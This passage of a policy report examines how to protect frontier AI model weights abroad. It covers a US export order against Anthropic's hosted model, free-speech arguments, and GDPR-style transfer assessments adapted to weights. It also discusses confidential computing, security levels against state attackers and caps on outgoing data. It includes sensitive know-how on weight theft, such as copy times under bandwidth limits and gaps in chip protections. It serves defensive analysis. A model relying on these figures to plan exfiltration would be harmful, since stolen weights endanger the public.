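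A challenger would have trouble winning on procedure alone, because Congress exempted the department's work under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the general federal rules on public comment and judicial review of agencies. The challenger would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop releases. Days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power in an essay, provided that it was used after outside testing and with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Egan thought that without broader safety regulation, the department might have only one-off private directives available. On that view, the department strained the meaning of "export" because it lacked a suitable law. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to act, by setting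 standards and a process for any licensing of frontier models.

### Weights, answers and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power over speech, so it matters whether a model's weights or answers count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly work as instructions to a machine. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads weights for that purpose.

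In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) gives two reasons why the amendment covers a model's answers. The first is that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. The second is that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. Barthold compares these choices with the editorial control that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media platforms.

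Rozenshtein and Barthold could both be right. Barthold's argument is more relevant to the June order because customers of Fable 5 received answers and no weights. One difficulty with the argument is that the order was aimed at foreigners, while the right to receive information belongs to Americans. The government could call the loss of American access a side effect of Anthropic's poor records. But officials could easily have foreseen that loss, and foreign nationals living in the United States have free speech rights too. The order's breadth would also count against it. A court might well let the government restrict working exploit code, which is closer to a tool than an opinion, and still object to a ban on everything else the model could write.

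Legion made a related argument that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". They may be, but the protection for such materials limits the sanctions statute, not the Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick relied on.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. Courts generally expect American officials who license speech to apply clear standards, decide promptly and allow for judicial review. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply, but gave it no reasons and no end date. Those protections would have been worthwhile even if a court later held that no speech was involved, because a developer needs to know what it must change to get its licence.

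### An unanswered lawsuit

Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argues, among other grounds, that the order goes beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

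The department withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and made a ruling less likely. American courts usually decline to judge an order that is no longer in effect. They make an exception when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence, which would help Legion there.

Withdrawing the order did not amount to conceding that its legal theory was wrong. Lutnick had left open the possibility of using it again, and at the end of September Khawam still treated the legal basis as an open question. BIS's November rule on remote access dealt with rented computing power. A developer advising an overseas customer therefore has to weigh BIS's old cloud letters against an order that lasted 18 days and that no court reviewed.

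### Sorting users by nationality

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of goods that inspectors can track by serial number. Anthropic's response to the order suggests that a hosted model also has an effective chokepoint, since the company closed it within hours. However, Anthropic had no way to tell which users to keep out.

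The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka calls it a privacy paradox that the order would have done far less damage if Anthropic had recorded its users' nationalities. But nationality alone does not determine who is a foreign person under the rule. A Canadian citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person, while a Canadian citizen working there on a temporary visa is. A host would also need to know users' immigration status and keep its records current. For hundreds of millions of users, that would mean a large new store of sensitive personal data, much of it about people who use the model only for routine tasks.

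A host may not know who the user is. When a company such as Legion builds a product on Fable 5, Anthropic's contract is with the company, but the requests may come from the company's employees or customers. An internet address gives only a rough location and can be disguised. Blocking users by address would also miss the sister in the American office and might wrongly exclude an American in Toronto.

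With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have checked customers' identities, as banks do before opening accounts, instead of shutting the model down worldwide. A nationality test is more practical for the few people who can reach the weights than for everyone who uses the model, because an employer already knows which of its engineers need a work visa. But it can keep out the people best able to repair a fault. For ordinary users, the test is also poorly targeted, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and a distiller who already buys accounts by the thousand can pay Americans to open them.

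In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick set a more manageable rule. He allowed Anthropic to serve named organisations, including their foreign employees, so the company had to check a list of partners instead of each user's nationality.

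## Transfer impact assessments, and what one for model weights would contain

With that second letter, the Commerce Department chose which organisations could use Mythos 5. Under the GDPR, the exporter makes most decisions of this kind itself and must be able to justify them afterwards. It does so in a transfer impact assessment, a written judgement of whether the recipient country's law and practice undermine the safeguards for a transfer. A developer could write one for its model weights without waiting for a government to decide whether remote access is a transfer.

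### The lawful routes

An exporter can skip the assessment if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate. Such a finding can cover a whole country, a territory or a single sector (Rijo, *Explaining data adequacy*, 2026). Canada's finding covers only private organisations' commercial activities, and Japan's excludes universities, newspapers and political bodies, according to *Transfer Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

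Courts can also strike down an adequacy finding, as the Court of Justice did in 2015 and 2020 with the first two arrangements for the United States. The EU's General Court upheld the third in September 2025, as Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, but it may not last either. LawFuel's *US Supreme Court FTC Ruling Raises Fresh Threat to EU–US Data Transfers* (2026) describes new doubts after *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court decided that the Federal Trade Commission, one of the arrangement's enforcers, may no longer be independent.

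Without an adequacy finding, the exporter usually relies on the Commission's standard clauses, though a multinational can instead adopt binding corporate rules for its own group. Both routes require the exporter to write an assessment. The exceptions for special situations do not, but a company whose foreign staff log in every night could hardly rely on them.

### Schrems II

In June 2013 Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where the authorities could monitor it. The dispute led to a second judgment from the Court of Justice (CJEU) in 2020, *Case C-311/18*, known as *Schrems II*. The Court struck down Privacy Shield, the second US arrangement for these transfers, because of what the European Parliament's *The CJEU judgment in the Schrems II case* calls invasive US surveillance programmes. It left the standard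 clauses in force but made them harder to rely on.

It reasoned that a contract binds the companies that sign it but not a foreign government, so the same clauses may be enough in one country but not in another. Before each kind of transfer, the exporter must check whether the destination country's law lets the importer keep its promises. If it doesn't, the exporter must add protections that fill the gap. If no protections would fill it, the exporter must not make the transfer, and the regulator must stop the transfer if the exporter doesn't.

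Protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to what the GDPR guarantees when read with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, though it need not be identical. The Court accepted that a foreign law can compel disclosure to the authorities and still be compatible with the clauses, provided it goes no further than a democratic society needs, for example to protect national security. The American programmes failed this test because their legal basis lacked the limits that EU law requires. An exporter is therefore comparing a foreign legal system with a written standard, which a large body of case law helps to interpret.

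### Six steps

The EDPB turned the judgment into a procedure in *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021):

1. Map the transfer. The exporter records which data go where, including remote access for support and anything the importer passes on to subcontractors.
2. Name the legal tool, such as an adequacy finding or the standard clauses.
3. Assess the country's law and practice. The exporter finds out whether public authorities could obtain the data from the importer or intercept them on the way, with or without the importer's knowledge.
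4. Add supplementary measures if there is a gap. These can be technical, contractual or organisational.
5. Take any formal steps. An exporter can add promises to the standard clauses without permission, but needs a regulator's approval if it contradicts them.
6. Review the assessment at suitable intervals, and have a way to stop the transfer promptly.

CNIL has turned these steps into a form, with separate boxes for remote access that allows downloading and remote access that does not. The exporter fills it in with the importer's help, because the importer should know its own country's laws and whether the authorities have ever asked it for data.

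### Does the likelihood of access count?

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency could lawfully demand a company's website statistics but has never shown any interest in them. Exporters and regulators disagree about whether the legal power alone rules out transferring the statistics.

In its November 2020 draft, the EDPB told exporters not to rely on "subjective" factors such as the likelihood of access. It removed that sentence from the final version, as IAPP's *EDPB's data transfer recommendations adopt a risk based approach with teeth* points out. An exporter may now proceed without extra measures if it has "no reason to believe" that the authorities will apply a problematic law to its data or its importer. It must show this in a detailed report that its legal representative endorses. The importer's own record of never having received a demand can support the conclusion, but the EDPB says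 it can never be decisive by itself.

Regulators have left little room for this argument in practice. After *Schrems II*, noyb filed 101 complaints about European web pages that used Google Analytics or Facebook Connect. Google replied that it had received no government requests for such data in 15 years. According to IAPP's *German court decision signals move toward risk based approach to data transfers*, regulators still reached more than 12 decisions against companies that used these or similar services, because a request remained possible in theory. FPF's guest post *What Happened to the Risk-Based Approach to Data Transfers* calls this attitude absolutist. Christakis (2024), in *The “Zero Risk” Fallacy*, argues that safeguards should be proportional to the likelihood and severity of harm, and that keeping data in Europe does not remove the risk of foreign access.

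A court in the German town of Traunstein was more flexible in 2024, when it rejected a user's suit against a social network, apparently Meta, over transfers to the United States. According to an IAPP analysis that Christakis co-wrote, the court found that the mere existence of American intelligence programmes did not make the transfers unlawful. The judgment is a fairly weak precedent for that position, because it came from a trial court and the user had chosen to publish his posts on a worldwide platform, unlike a patient whose hospital sends her records abroad.

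Google's 15 years without a request are more reassuring for website statistics than they would be for model weights. If requests arrive at random and at a steady rate, that record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every five years (at that rate the chance of seeing none in 15 years is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent). This limit applies to Google Analytics as a whole. The risk to any one of the many websites that use it is far smaller, and banning harmless statistics on that basis seems excessive. But a frontier model is one file, and one successful demand would be enough to take all of it. A developer with the same record could not rule out a demand every six or seven years, which is far too often for an irreversible loss.

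### A worked assessment

Suppose a European developer replaces the Indian support firm with its own subsidiary in Bengaluru. The subsidiary employs the engineer and eleven colleagues, who maintain servers in Frankfurt that hold a model with a trillion weights. The developer's policy requires an EDPB-style assessment, whether or not the weights contain personal data.

The developer starts by listing who can log in and what each account permits. Eight of the twelve people can only restart programs and read error logs. Three can install software on the servers, which in practice lets them read the weights or run the model. The team's manager has no account on those machines but can create one. The developer should record these last four people as having access to the weights, plus anyone at a subcontractor who covers the night shift. CNIL's form has room for most of this, but it would need another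 box for someone who can run the model but cannot copy it. The boxes for health data and criminal records would have to be replaced with questions about what the model can do and whether its weights are already public.

The legal tool is hard to name because the Commission wrote its standard clauses for personal data, so the developer would have to draft its own contract with the subsidiary. The contract could forbid copying, require consent for every subcontractor, and oblige the subsidiary to report any official demand at once and challenge it where possible. A parent company gains little by suing its own subsidiary, but the contract would give the manager in Bengaluru something to show an official and a reason to call Frankfurt before complying.

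The developer then needs to know which laws could compel the staff. Local lawyers could tell it whether the authorities can give orders to an individual engineer as well as to the company, whether they can make her fetch a file from abroad, and whether she would be allowed to tell her employer. An expert analysis of India commissioned by the EDPB would help. The EDPB also notes that section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires some companies to hand over any data in their "possession, custody or control", which may include encryption keys. A law with similar wording might cover a password for a server in Frankfurt.

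It is harder to find out what the authorities do in practice. For personal data, an exporter can look at what has happened to other companies in the same sector. Only a handful of companies have frontier weights, and they have not had them for long, so a developer's truthful report that it knows of no authority that has demanded weights would be weak evidence.

The assessment also has to state that the developer would permanently lose control of the complete model. The clauses require an importer of personal data to return or destroy the data when it can no longer keep its promises, which a cooperative company will probably do. An intelligence agency that has obtained a frontier model will not return or destroy it, so the developer has to depend on measures that take effect before anyone copies the file.

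The EDPB warns that contracts and internal policies alone will generally not stop an authority with the power to demand access. An authority can only make an engineer do what she is able to do, so the developer gets the most protection by limiting what the engineers' accounts permit. It could allow only staff in Frankfurt to create accounts, let the three engineers install only software that a colleague in Europe has approved, and add technical barriers to copying. If these measures worked, nobody in Bengaluru could take the weights without help from Europe.

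The developer could adopt the EDPB's requirement that a legal representative endorse the report, so that a named person is responsible for it. The developer would have to check separately whether export control law applied.

The assessment should also list in advance the events that would end access. These might include a new law on compelled assistance, an official demand, the sale of the subsidiary, or a new model with much more dangerous abilities. A periodic review would catch most of these, but it would be too slow to stop someone from copying the weights, which takes 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer capped the rate at ten megabits per second, copying would take a little over nine days, so a weekly check of the traffic logs would come in time. But a thief who stored each weight in half the space, with some loss of quality, would need less than five days, so the checks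 would have to be more frequent than that.

### What the form cannot measure

Much of a transfer impact assessment is as useful for model weights as for a customer database. The developer still has to identify the recipient, find out who could compel it, and trace which subcontractors would also get access. The main difficulty is deciding what result would be good enough.

The GDPR and the Charter set the standard for protecting personal data, but no comparable text sets out how well a country should protect another country's AI models. The developer could therefore establish that Indian authorities have wide powers, but not whether those powers are too wide. Borrowing the privacy test would not help and might give the wrong answer. A foreign government could pass a clear law, supervised by judges, that allowed orders to hand over model weights when national security required it. Such an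 order might well be necessary and proportionate, and so acceptable under *Schrems II*, but the developer would still have lost the model to a foreign state.

The closest equivalent to a list of adequate countries for model weights was in BIS's withdrawn framework, but that list reflected diplomacy more than a comparison of laws.

A transfer of weights also has no identifiable person to protect. Much of CNIL's form is about whether people can see, correct and delete their data, and whether they can go to court in the importer's country. Those questions have no equivalent for a model that someone might use to attack a hospital's computers, because nobody can identify the patients in advance. This also affects enforcement. The *Schrems II* ruling came about because one man could complain about his own data. A future victim of a stolen model would have no reason to know that an account in Bengaluru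 existed.

Theft is the other large gap. The EDPB tells exporters to consider secret access by the authorities of the importer's country, so the form covers some espionage. It does not cover criminal groups, another state's spies, or an engineer who takes a bribe. The GDPR's general duty of security covers these threats to personal data. For weights, they may well be a bigger danger than lawful demands, and they have less to do with the country's laws. A developer could correctly conclude that a country has excellent courts and still lose its model to a dishonest administrator there, or to one in Frankfurt, for whom it would have written no assessment.

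### Self-assessment or a licence

Ireland's Data Protection Commission reasons that exporters have to verify the protection themselves because no authority approves these transfers beforehand. Another system is hard to imagine for personal data, since companies make far too many transfers for an authority to examine each one. The exporter also knows its own systems better than an official would. But it is judging a project it wants to go ahead, and it may know little about how a foreign state behaves.

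The evidence on the cost of transfer impact assessments consists mainly of complaints. CNIL consulted on a draft of its guide between December 2023 and February 2024, and summarised the 34 responses in *Public consultation on the practical guide “Transfer Impact Assessment”* (2025). Respondents said that analysing foreign law was complex and expensive, and that even companies with their own lawyers would probably need outside specialists. Several said uncooperative importers were the main obstacle. Others thought the results were subjective and feared that exporters would apply the rules inconsistently. These complaints are plausible, but CNIL's summary gives no figures for hours or money, and people who are satisfied with a procedure seldom respond to a consultation about it.

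Some respondents wanted CNIL or the EDPB to assess foreign laws once for everybody. CNIL declined, saying that this was the Commission's job, in adequacy decisions, and that the analysis depends on the details of a particular transfer, which only the exporter and importer control. It also said that an exporter that finds the necessary measures too expensive must not make the transfer.

There is even less evidence on the quality of assessments. The Data Protection Commission found in 2025 that TikTok, which had ample money for lawyers, had failed to assess Chinese law adequately. A large budget evidently does not guarantee a sound assessment, but one company that a regulator chose to investigate cannot show how often assessments fail.

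If the developer in the example needed a licence instead, officials would decide before anyone in Bengaluru logged in. They could use intelligence that no company has and compare one developer's arrangements with another's. The timing is the strongest argument for licensing access to weights, because a fine imposed later cannot recover weights that have been copied. The objection that officials could never handle so many cases is also much weaker here, because a frontier developer probably has only a few foreign arrangements that give access to weights, and it can handle the paperwork.

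Licensing has its own drawbacks, as the June 2026 order showed. If an engineer has to wait three weeks for permission to repair a server, a security hole may stay open that long. A government could reduce this problem by approving a standing arrangement instead of each login, with named roles and limits.

A transfer assessment for model weights could also divide the work differently from the GDPR. Officials would assess the foreign country and publish their conclusions, much as CNIL's respondents wanted. The developer would assess its own accounts, staff and subcontractors, and submit that assessment as its licence application. Officials would still need to inspect the systems from time to time, because a developer that reports three people with access to the weights may have overlooked a manager who can create an account for someone else.

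## Technical safeguards for transfers and for model weights

A developer that finds a gap in the assessment for its weights will probably look for technical measures first, since a contract does not bind a foreign government. For personal data, the EDPB (2021) worked through seven typical situations in an annex to its recommendations. It considered a technical measure effective in five of them, subject to conditions, but could not think of an effective one for the other two, which cover much of what companies do abroad.

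### What the EDPB accepts

The easiest case is a backup that a European company encrypts before sending it to a storage firm abroad, keeping the keys in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection. Authorities in the firm's country can order it to hand over the files but cannot read them. The encryption has to withstand those authorities' computing power. An agency could also store the files until it can break the encryption, so the EDPB accepts the measure only if decryption at that point would no longer infringe anyone's rights.

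A company can also send pseudonymised data abroad, for example for research, if it alone keeps the information that links the data to people. It must check that authorities there could not identify anyone by combining the data with what they already have. The EDPB warns that records of how people use online services are especially risky, because those authorities may have obtained matching records from the service.

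With split processing, a company divides data between firms in different countries so that no firm can interpret its share, then combines the results itself. This fails if those countries' authorities work together. The EDPB also accepts strong encryption to protect data from authorities that tap the cables carrying it, and encrypted transfers to a recipient whom local law protects from disclosure demands, such as a doctor or lawyer bound by professional secrecy.

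Encrypted backups work as well for weights as for personal data. The encryption may not need to last as long for weights, because a thief gains little from decrypting a model once anyone can download a better one, while a diagnosis can embarrass a patient for life.

Pseudonymisation is harder to apply to model weights because they have no equivalent of the names in personal data, which can be removed to make the rest harmless. The nearest equivalent may be a dummy model of the same size with random weights. Multiplying random numbers takes about as long as multiplying trained ones, so an engineer could often use the dummy to find out why a server is slow, but not why the model's answers have become worse.

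Split processing might mean running half of a model's layers in Frankfurt and the other half in Bengaluru. Neither site would have a working model, but each would have a readable half, so the split would not meet the EDPB's condition that nobody can interpret a share. It would also be slow, because the model needs each token before it can compute the next, and every token would require a round trip of about 15,000 kilometres. Light in an optical fibre takes about 75 milliseconds to cover that distance, which would limit a conversation to about 13 tokens a second even if the computing took no time.

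### When someone abroad needs readable data

The EDPB wrote that it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for two situations. In the first, a cloud provider or other processor abroad needs unencrypted data to do its job, which the EDPB says can include technical support. In the second, a company lets a firm abroad, often in the same group, view data for shared business purposes such as personnel services or phoning customers.

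Its reasoning is that encryption protects data only from people without the key. A company can encrypt the data in transit and on disk, but if the importer can read it, authorities in the importer's country can order the importer to hand over a readable version. The conclusion applies only where those authorities have powers that fail the *Schrems II* test and the law granting those powers affects the transfer in practice.

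A critique on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, argued that companies might read these examples as leaving no route for transfers that European businesses depend on. It called for safeguards that vary with the risk. The EDPB kept both examples in its final text. They seem technically accurate, since no encryption can hide a telephone number from the person who has to dial it. The critics' case is stronger on whether the law should forbid the call.

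The EDPB accepted that new technology might one day let a cloud provider process data without access to it in readable form. It said nothing similar about staff who view data, presumably because their job requires them to read it.

With ordinary hosting, a model's weights are unencrypted in memory while it runs, so a foreign data centre's administrators may be able to read them. Some methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they are not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models require.

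The EDPB's reasoning applies less well to the engineer's work. Answering a customer's complaint requires reading the customer's record, but an engineer can restart a server, replace a failed drive and usually repair a slow model without seeing the weights. Hiding the data from the person doing the work would therefore be practical for most server maintenance, though useless for most customer service. The main exceptions are people who train, fine-tune or study the internals of the model, because their software needs direct access to the weights.

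### Running a model on a machine whose owner cannot see it

Confidential computing is the technology closest to what the EDPB had left room for. It uses features of the chip to hide data from the machine's operator while the machine computes with them. For a model in a data centre abroad, it could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a service that it controls. It also records a fingerprint of the program that may use them, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
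2. The foreign machine sets up a sealed environment, or trusted execution environment. The hardware stops the operating system, and anyone who administers it, from reading the memory inside. It also turns off the tools that programmers normally use to inspect a running program.
3. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed environment and signs it with a secret key built into the machine. The signed statement is called an attestation.
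4. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If both are right, it releases the key for the weights to the sealed environment and to nothing else.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

AI chips complicate this because they are separate from the computer's main processor, and the weights have to move from one to the other. In the more secure design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the AI chip can obtain the decryption key, and the main processor passes on encrypted data it cannot read. In another design, a sealed environment on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the AI chip. This is easier to combine with existing systems, but it exposes the decrypted weights in one more place.

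A developer can prevent its own staff, as well as the data centre's, from reading the weights directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for models with dangerous abilities, a developer may want to keep the weights sealed in this way from the start of training. The engineer in Bengaluru could then have an administrator's account on the server without having access to the weights.

Sealing also lets a developer send weights to places it does not control. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a design in which a customer runs a model on its own premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. Under 4E091, the withdrawn American export control, sending weights to a foreign customer this way could have required a licence, even though the customer would have got little more than an API user gets.

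### What sealing costs and leaves open

Confidential computing appears to slow models only slightly. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell chips can run a model at up to 98 per cent of normal speed with it turned on. That is the seller's best-case figure, but even at 95 per cent a developer would need only about one extra machine for every nineteen. Blackwell systems can link up to eight chips in this mode, about enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 chips.

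The added labour may be a larger burden. Sealing turns off performance counters and other inspection tools, because someone could misuse them to learn about the data inside. Engineers normally use those counters to find out why a model is running slowly. A developer therefore needs good test systems, such as the dummy model, or staff it trusts with more access.

Support for confidential computing also varies between chips. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Google's own AI chips did not yet have it, and that developers increasingly spread their models over several makes of chip and several clouds. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as secure as the least protected system that holds them.

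The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states. It points out that makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. It adds that Blackwell relies on the main processor for part of its isolation, and that current systems do not prevent approved operations from leaking data in combination. The draft calls for AI chips that control their own memory and resist tampering, but warns that such features take years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware to protect weights where sealed environments are not secure enough.

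Physical attacks are a serious risk in a transfer, because a foreign government can send officers to a data centre in its territory. If the government only orders the operator to copy the weights, confidential computing should prevent it, since the operator cannot read them. It protects less reliably against a well-equipped agency that seizes the running machines. The developer also has to trust the company that built the signing keys into the hardware, and every employee who can approve a new program for the sealed environment.

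It is unclear whether the EDPB would accept confidential computing for personal data. The operator can no longer read the data, which removes the main reason for rejecting cloud processing. But in the backup scenario that the EDPB accepts, the keys stay with the exporter or another trusted party, whereas confidential computing sends a key into a machine abroad. Perhaps the best reading is that the exporter still controls the key if the hardware works as promised, in which case the legal answer depends on a technical fact that few exporters could check.

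Hiding the weights protects them against copying but does not restrict use of the model. A customer, or an engineer with permission to send prompts, gets the same answers whether or not the weights are hidden, so a developer still needs filters and account checks to guard against misuse.

### Five levels of attacker

For theft, which a transfer assessment mostly leaves out, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues supplied a widely used scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers whom a system could probably stop:

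- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies, in most of their standard operations.
- SL5: the most capable of those institutions, in most of their top-priority operations.

*Securing AI Model Weights* strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for security levels 4 and 5 (SL4 and SL5), with protection against physical attacks and code that has been audited and signed in advance.

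Thiergart and colleagues have since tried to turn SL5 into a specification. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave" within a single building. Only signed and tested software may run there, and the surrounding network has no connection to the internet. Keeping these systems in one building is almost the opposite of split processing. The EDPB wanted to prevent any one government from obtaining all the data, whereas a weight enclave gives attackers fewer buildings and cables to attack.

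The engineer in Bengaluru could log in to such a network only from a facility built to a standard adapted from the rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence, and connected through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even these measures can secure a long-distance connection against a determined state. If they cannot, the highest level of security would rule out administering weights from abroad, whether or not the law counted it as a transfer. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

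RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the techniques and know-how that make models better, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. It notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of these insights. A rule about remote viewing therefore suits them much better than it suits weights. An engineer who reads a page of training code may learn what took a rival's researchers a year to discover, and sealing the weights would not stop her from seeing that page.

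### What developers say they meet

Developers do not claim to be near the top of the scale. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it aims to protect the weights of its stronger models against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. That aim excludes "sophisticated insiders" and state programmes that target the company specifically.

The definition of sophisticated insiders includes anyone with persistent access to systems that process model weights, and anyone who can request such access for a limited time. The three engineers in Bengaluru who can install software on the servers would qualify, even if their skills are ordinary. A developer with the same policy could not cite it as a safeguard against these engineers, or against an official who gives them orders.

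rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog, says that the later report keeps those exclusions and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed against states. Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes other routes to its models. Better defences against distillation and stricter customer checks make a stolen copy worth more to someone who can no longer get what they want through an API.

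Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework requires the company's own intermediate standard, "Security Level 2+", for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. The standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. The analysis supports the higher standard but criticizes the company for still relying mostly on its own judgement of whether it complies.

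Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research. It describes this as a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had earlier committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world might be less safe. That may be true of a pause in research, but it is a weaker reason to keep a contractor's account open, because a developer can restrict foreign access to its weights without falling far behind its competitors.

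The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had made no public commitments on security. The lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring, because copying leaves the original in place, so a victim might not notice, and a company that did notice might not announce it.

Developers' security policies also overlap with legal requirements. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the United States, Anthropic covers laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, because those laws define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds. A developer applying for permission to give foreign staff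 access to weights could probably reuse much of this paperwork, but would have to add who can log in and from where.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are easier to protect than a customer database because they are so large. A thief can send a thousand customer addresses over almost any connection in a second, but needs nearly the whole weight file to run the model.

An administrator who types commands and reads error messages needs very little bandwidth. With a cap of 100 kilobits a second, copying a trillion weights at one byte each would take about two and a half years. Compressing the file to half its size would cut that to about 15 months, by which time the developer should have noticed and may have released a better model.

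Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such limits in May 2025. It says the limits are meant to make a large theft slower and easier to detect. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain weights. Thiergart and colleagues want such limits built into hardware, so that they hold even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices.

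Customers' traffic is a harder problem. With 100,000 simultaneous conversations, the host may have to let out up to 170 megabits a second, enough to carry a trillion weights in about 13 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap only works if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest sending out less, for example by removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check that the outgoing traffic consists of the model's answers, which is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

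For the subsidiary in Bengaluru, the simplest solution is to keep the engineers' traffic separate from the customers' traffic. The engineers' connection can then have a very low cap, because no customer depends on it. The cap would protect the weights even if an authority compelled all twelve employees at once, provided none of them could change it. It would not stop them from running the model on the servers in Frankfurt, since a question and its answer use almost no capacity.

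### Supervision and Microsoft's digital escorts

Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. When the request comes from abroad, the approver's location matters. If both employees work in Bengaluru, one Indian order could cover them both, but an approver in Frankfurt can refuse without breaking Indian law. Splitting the authority over access between countries, instead of splitting the weights, achieves much of what the EDPB wanted from split processing and slows access far less.

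With a "warrant canary", the importer regularly publishes a signed message, for example at least once a day, confirming that it has received no disclosure order, and stops if one arrives. To keep officials from forcing a false message, the EDPB suggests requiring several people's signatures or having someone outside the country sign. For weights, a missing message could automatically close the accounts.

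A developer can separate other duties on the same principle. The person who writes a program for the servers should not also approve it, and the manager who creates accounts should not be able to raise the cap on outgoing data. For models at the most dangerous level of capability, Anthropic's policy recommends controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive.

All of this works only if the second person understands the request. Microsoft's work for the Pentagon shows how this can fail. For nearly a decade, the company used engineers in China to service the Defense Department's computer systems, according to *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025). People who handled sensitive data had to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft worked around the requirement by having supervisors in the United States,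 called digital escorts, oversee the engineers. The escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise engineers with far more advanced technical skills. Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the programme until the newsroom ProPublica reported on it.

Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using engineers in China to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned the practice. In December, President Trump signed a defence law that prohibits anyone in China and other adversarial countries from accessing those systems. Hegseth had said that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain them.

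Dudley and Burke describe a serious exposure to hacking, not a known theft, so the case cannot show how often escorted access leads to theft. But it is good evidence that supervision can satisfy a rule about who handles data without giving much protection. A colleague in Frankfurt who approves a program at two in the morning because the service is down could be in the same position as an escort. The developer would need to give that colleague time, training and the authority to refuse. A record of refused requests would be a better sign that the system works than a record of approvals.

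The case also suggests relying on technical limits before supervision. An escort has to catch every harmful command, and there is much less to catch if the account cannot read the weights and the connection is so slow that copying them out would take at least a year.

### Matching the measures

| Measure for personal data | Counterpart for weights | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage with the keys in Europe | Encrypted backup with the keys held by the developer | The model cannot run while its weights stay encrypted |
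| Encryption along the route | Encrypted links between data centres | Access at either end |
| Pseudonymised data | A dummy model with random weights for maintenance | Work that needs the real model |
| A recipient with a legal duty of secrecy | No established counterpart | A government that orders local staff to help |
| Processing split between countries | Approval split between people in different countries | An approver who does not understand the request, or colludes |
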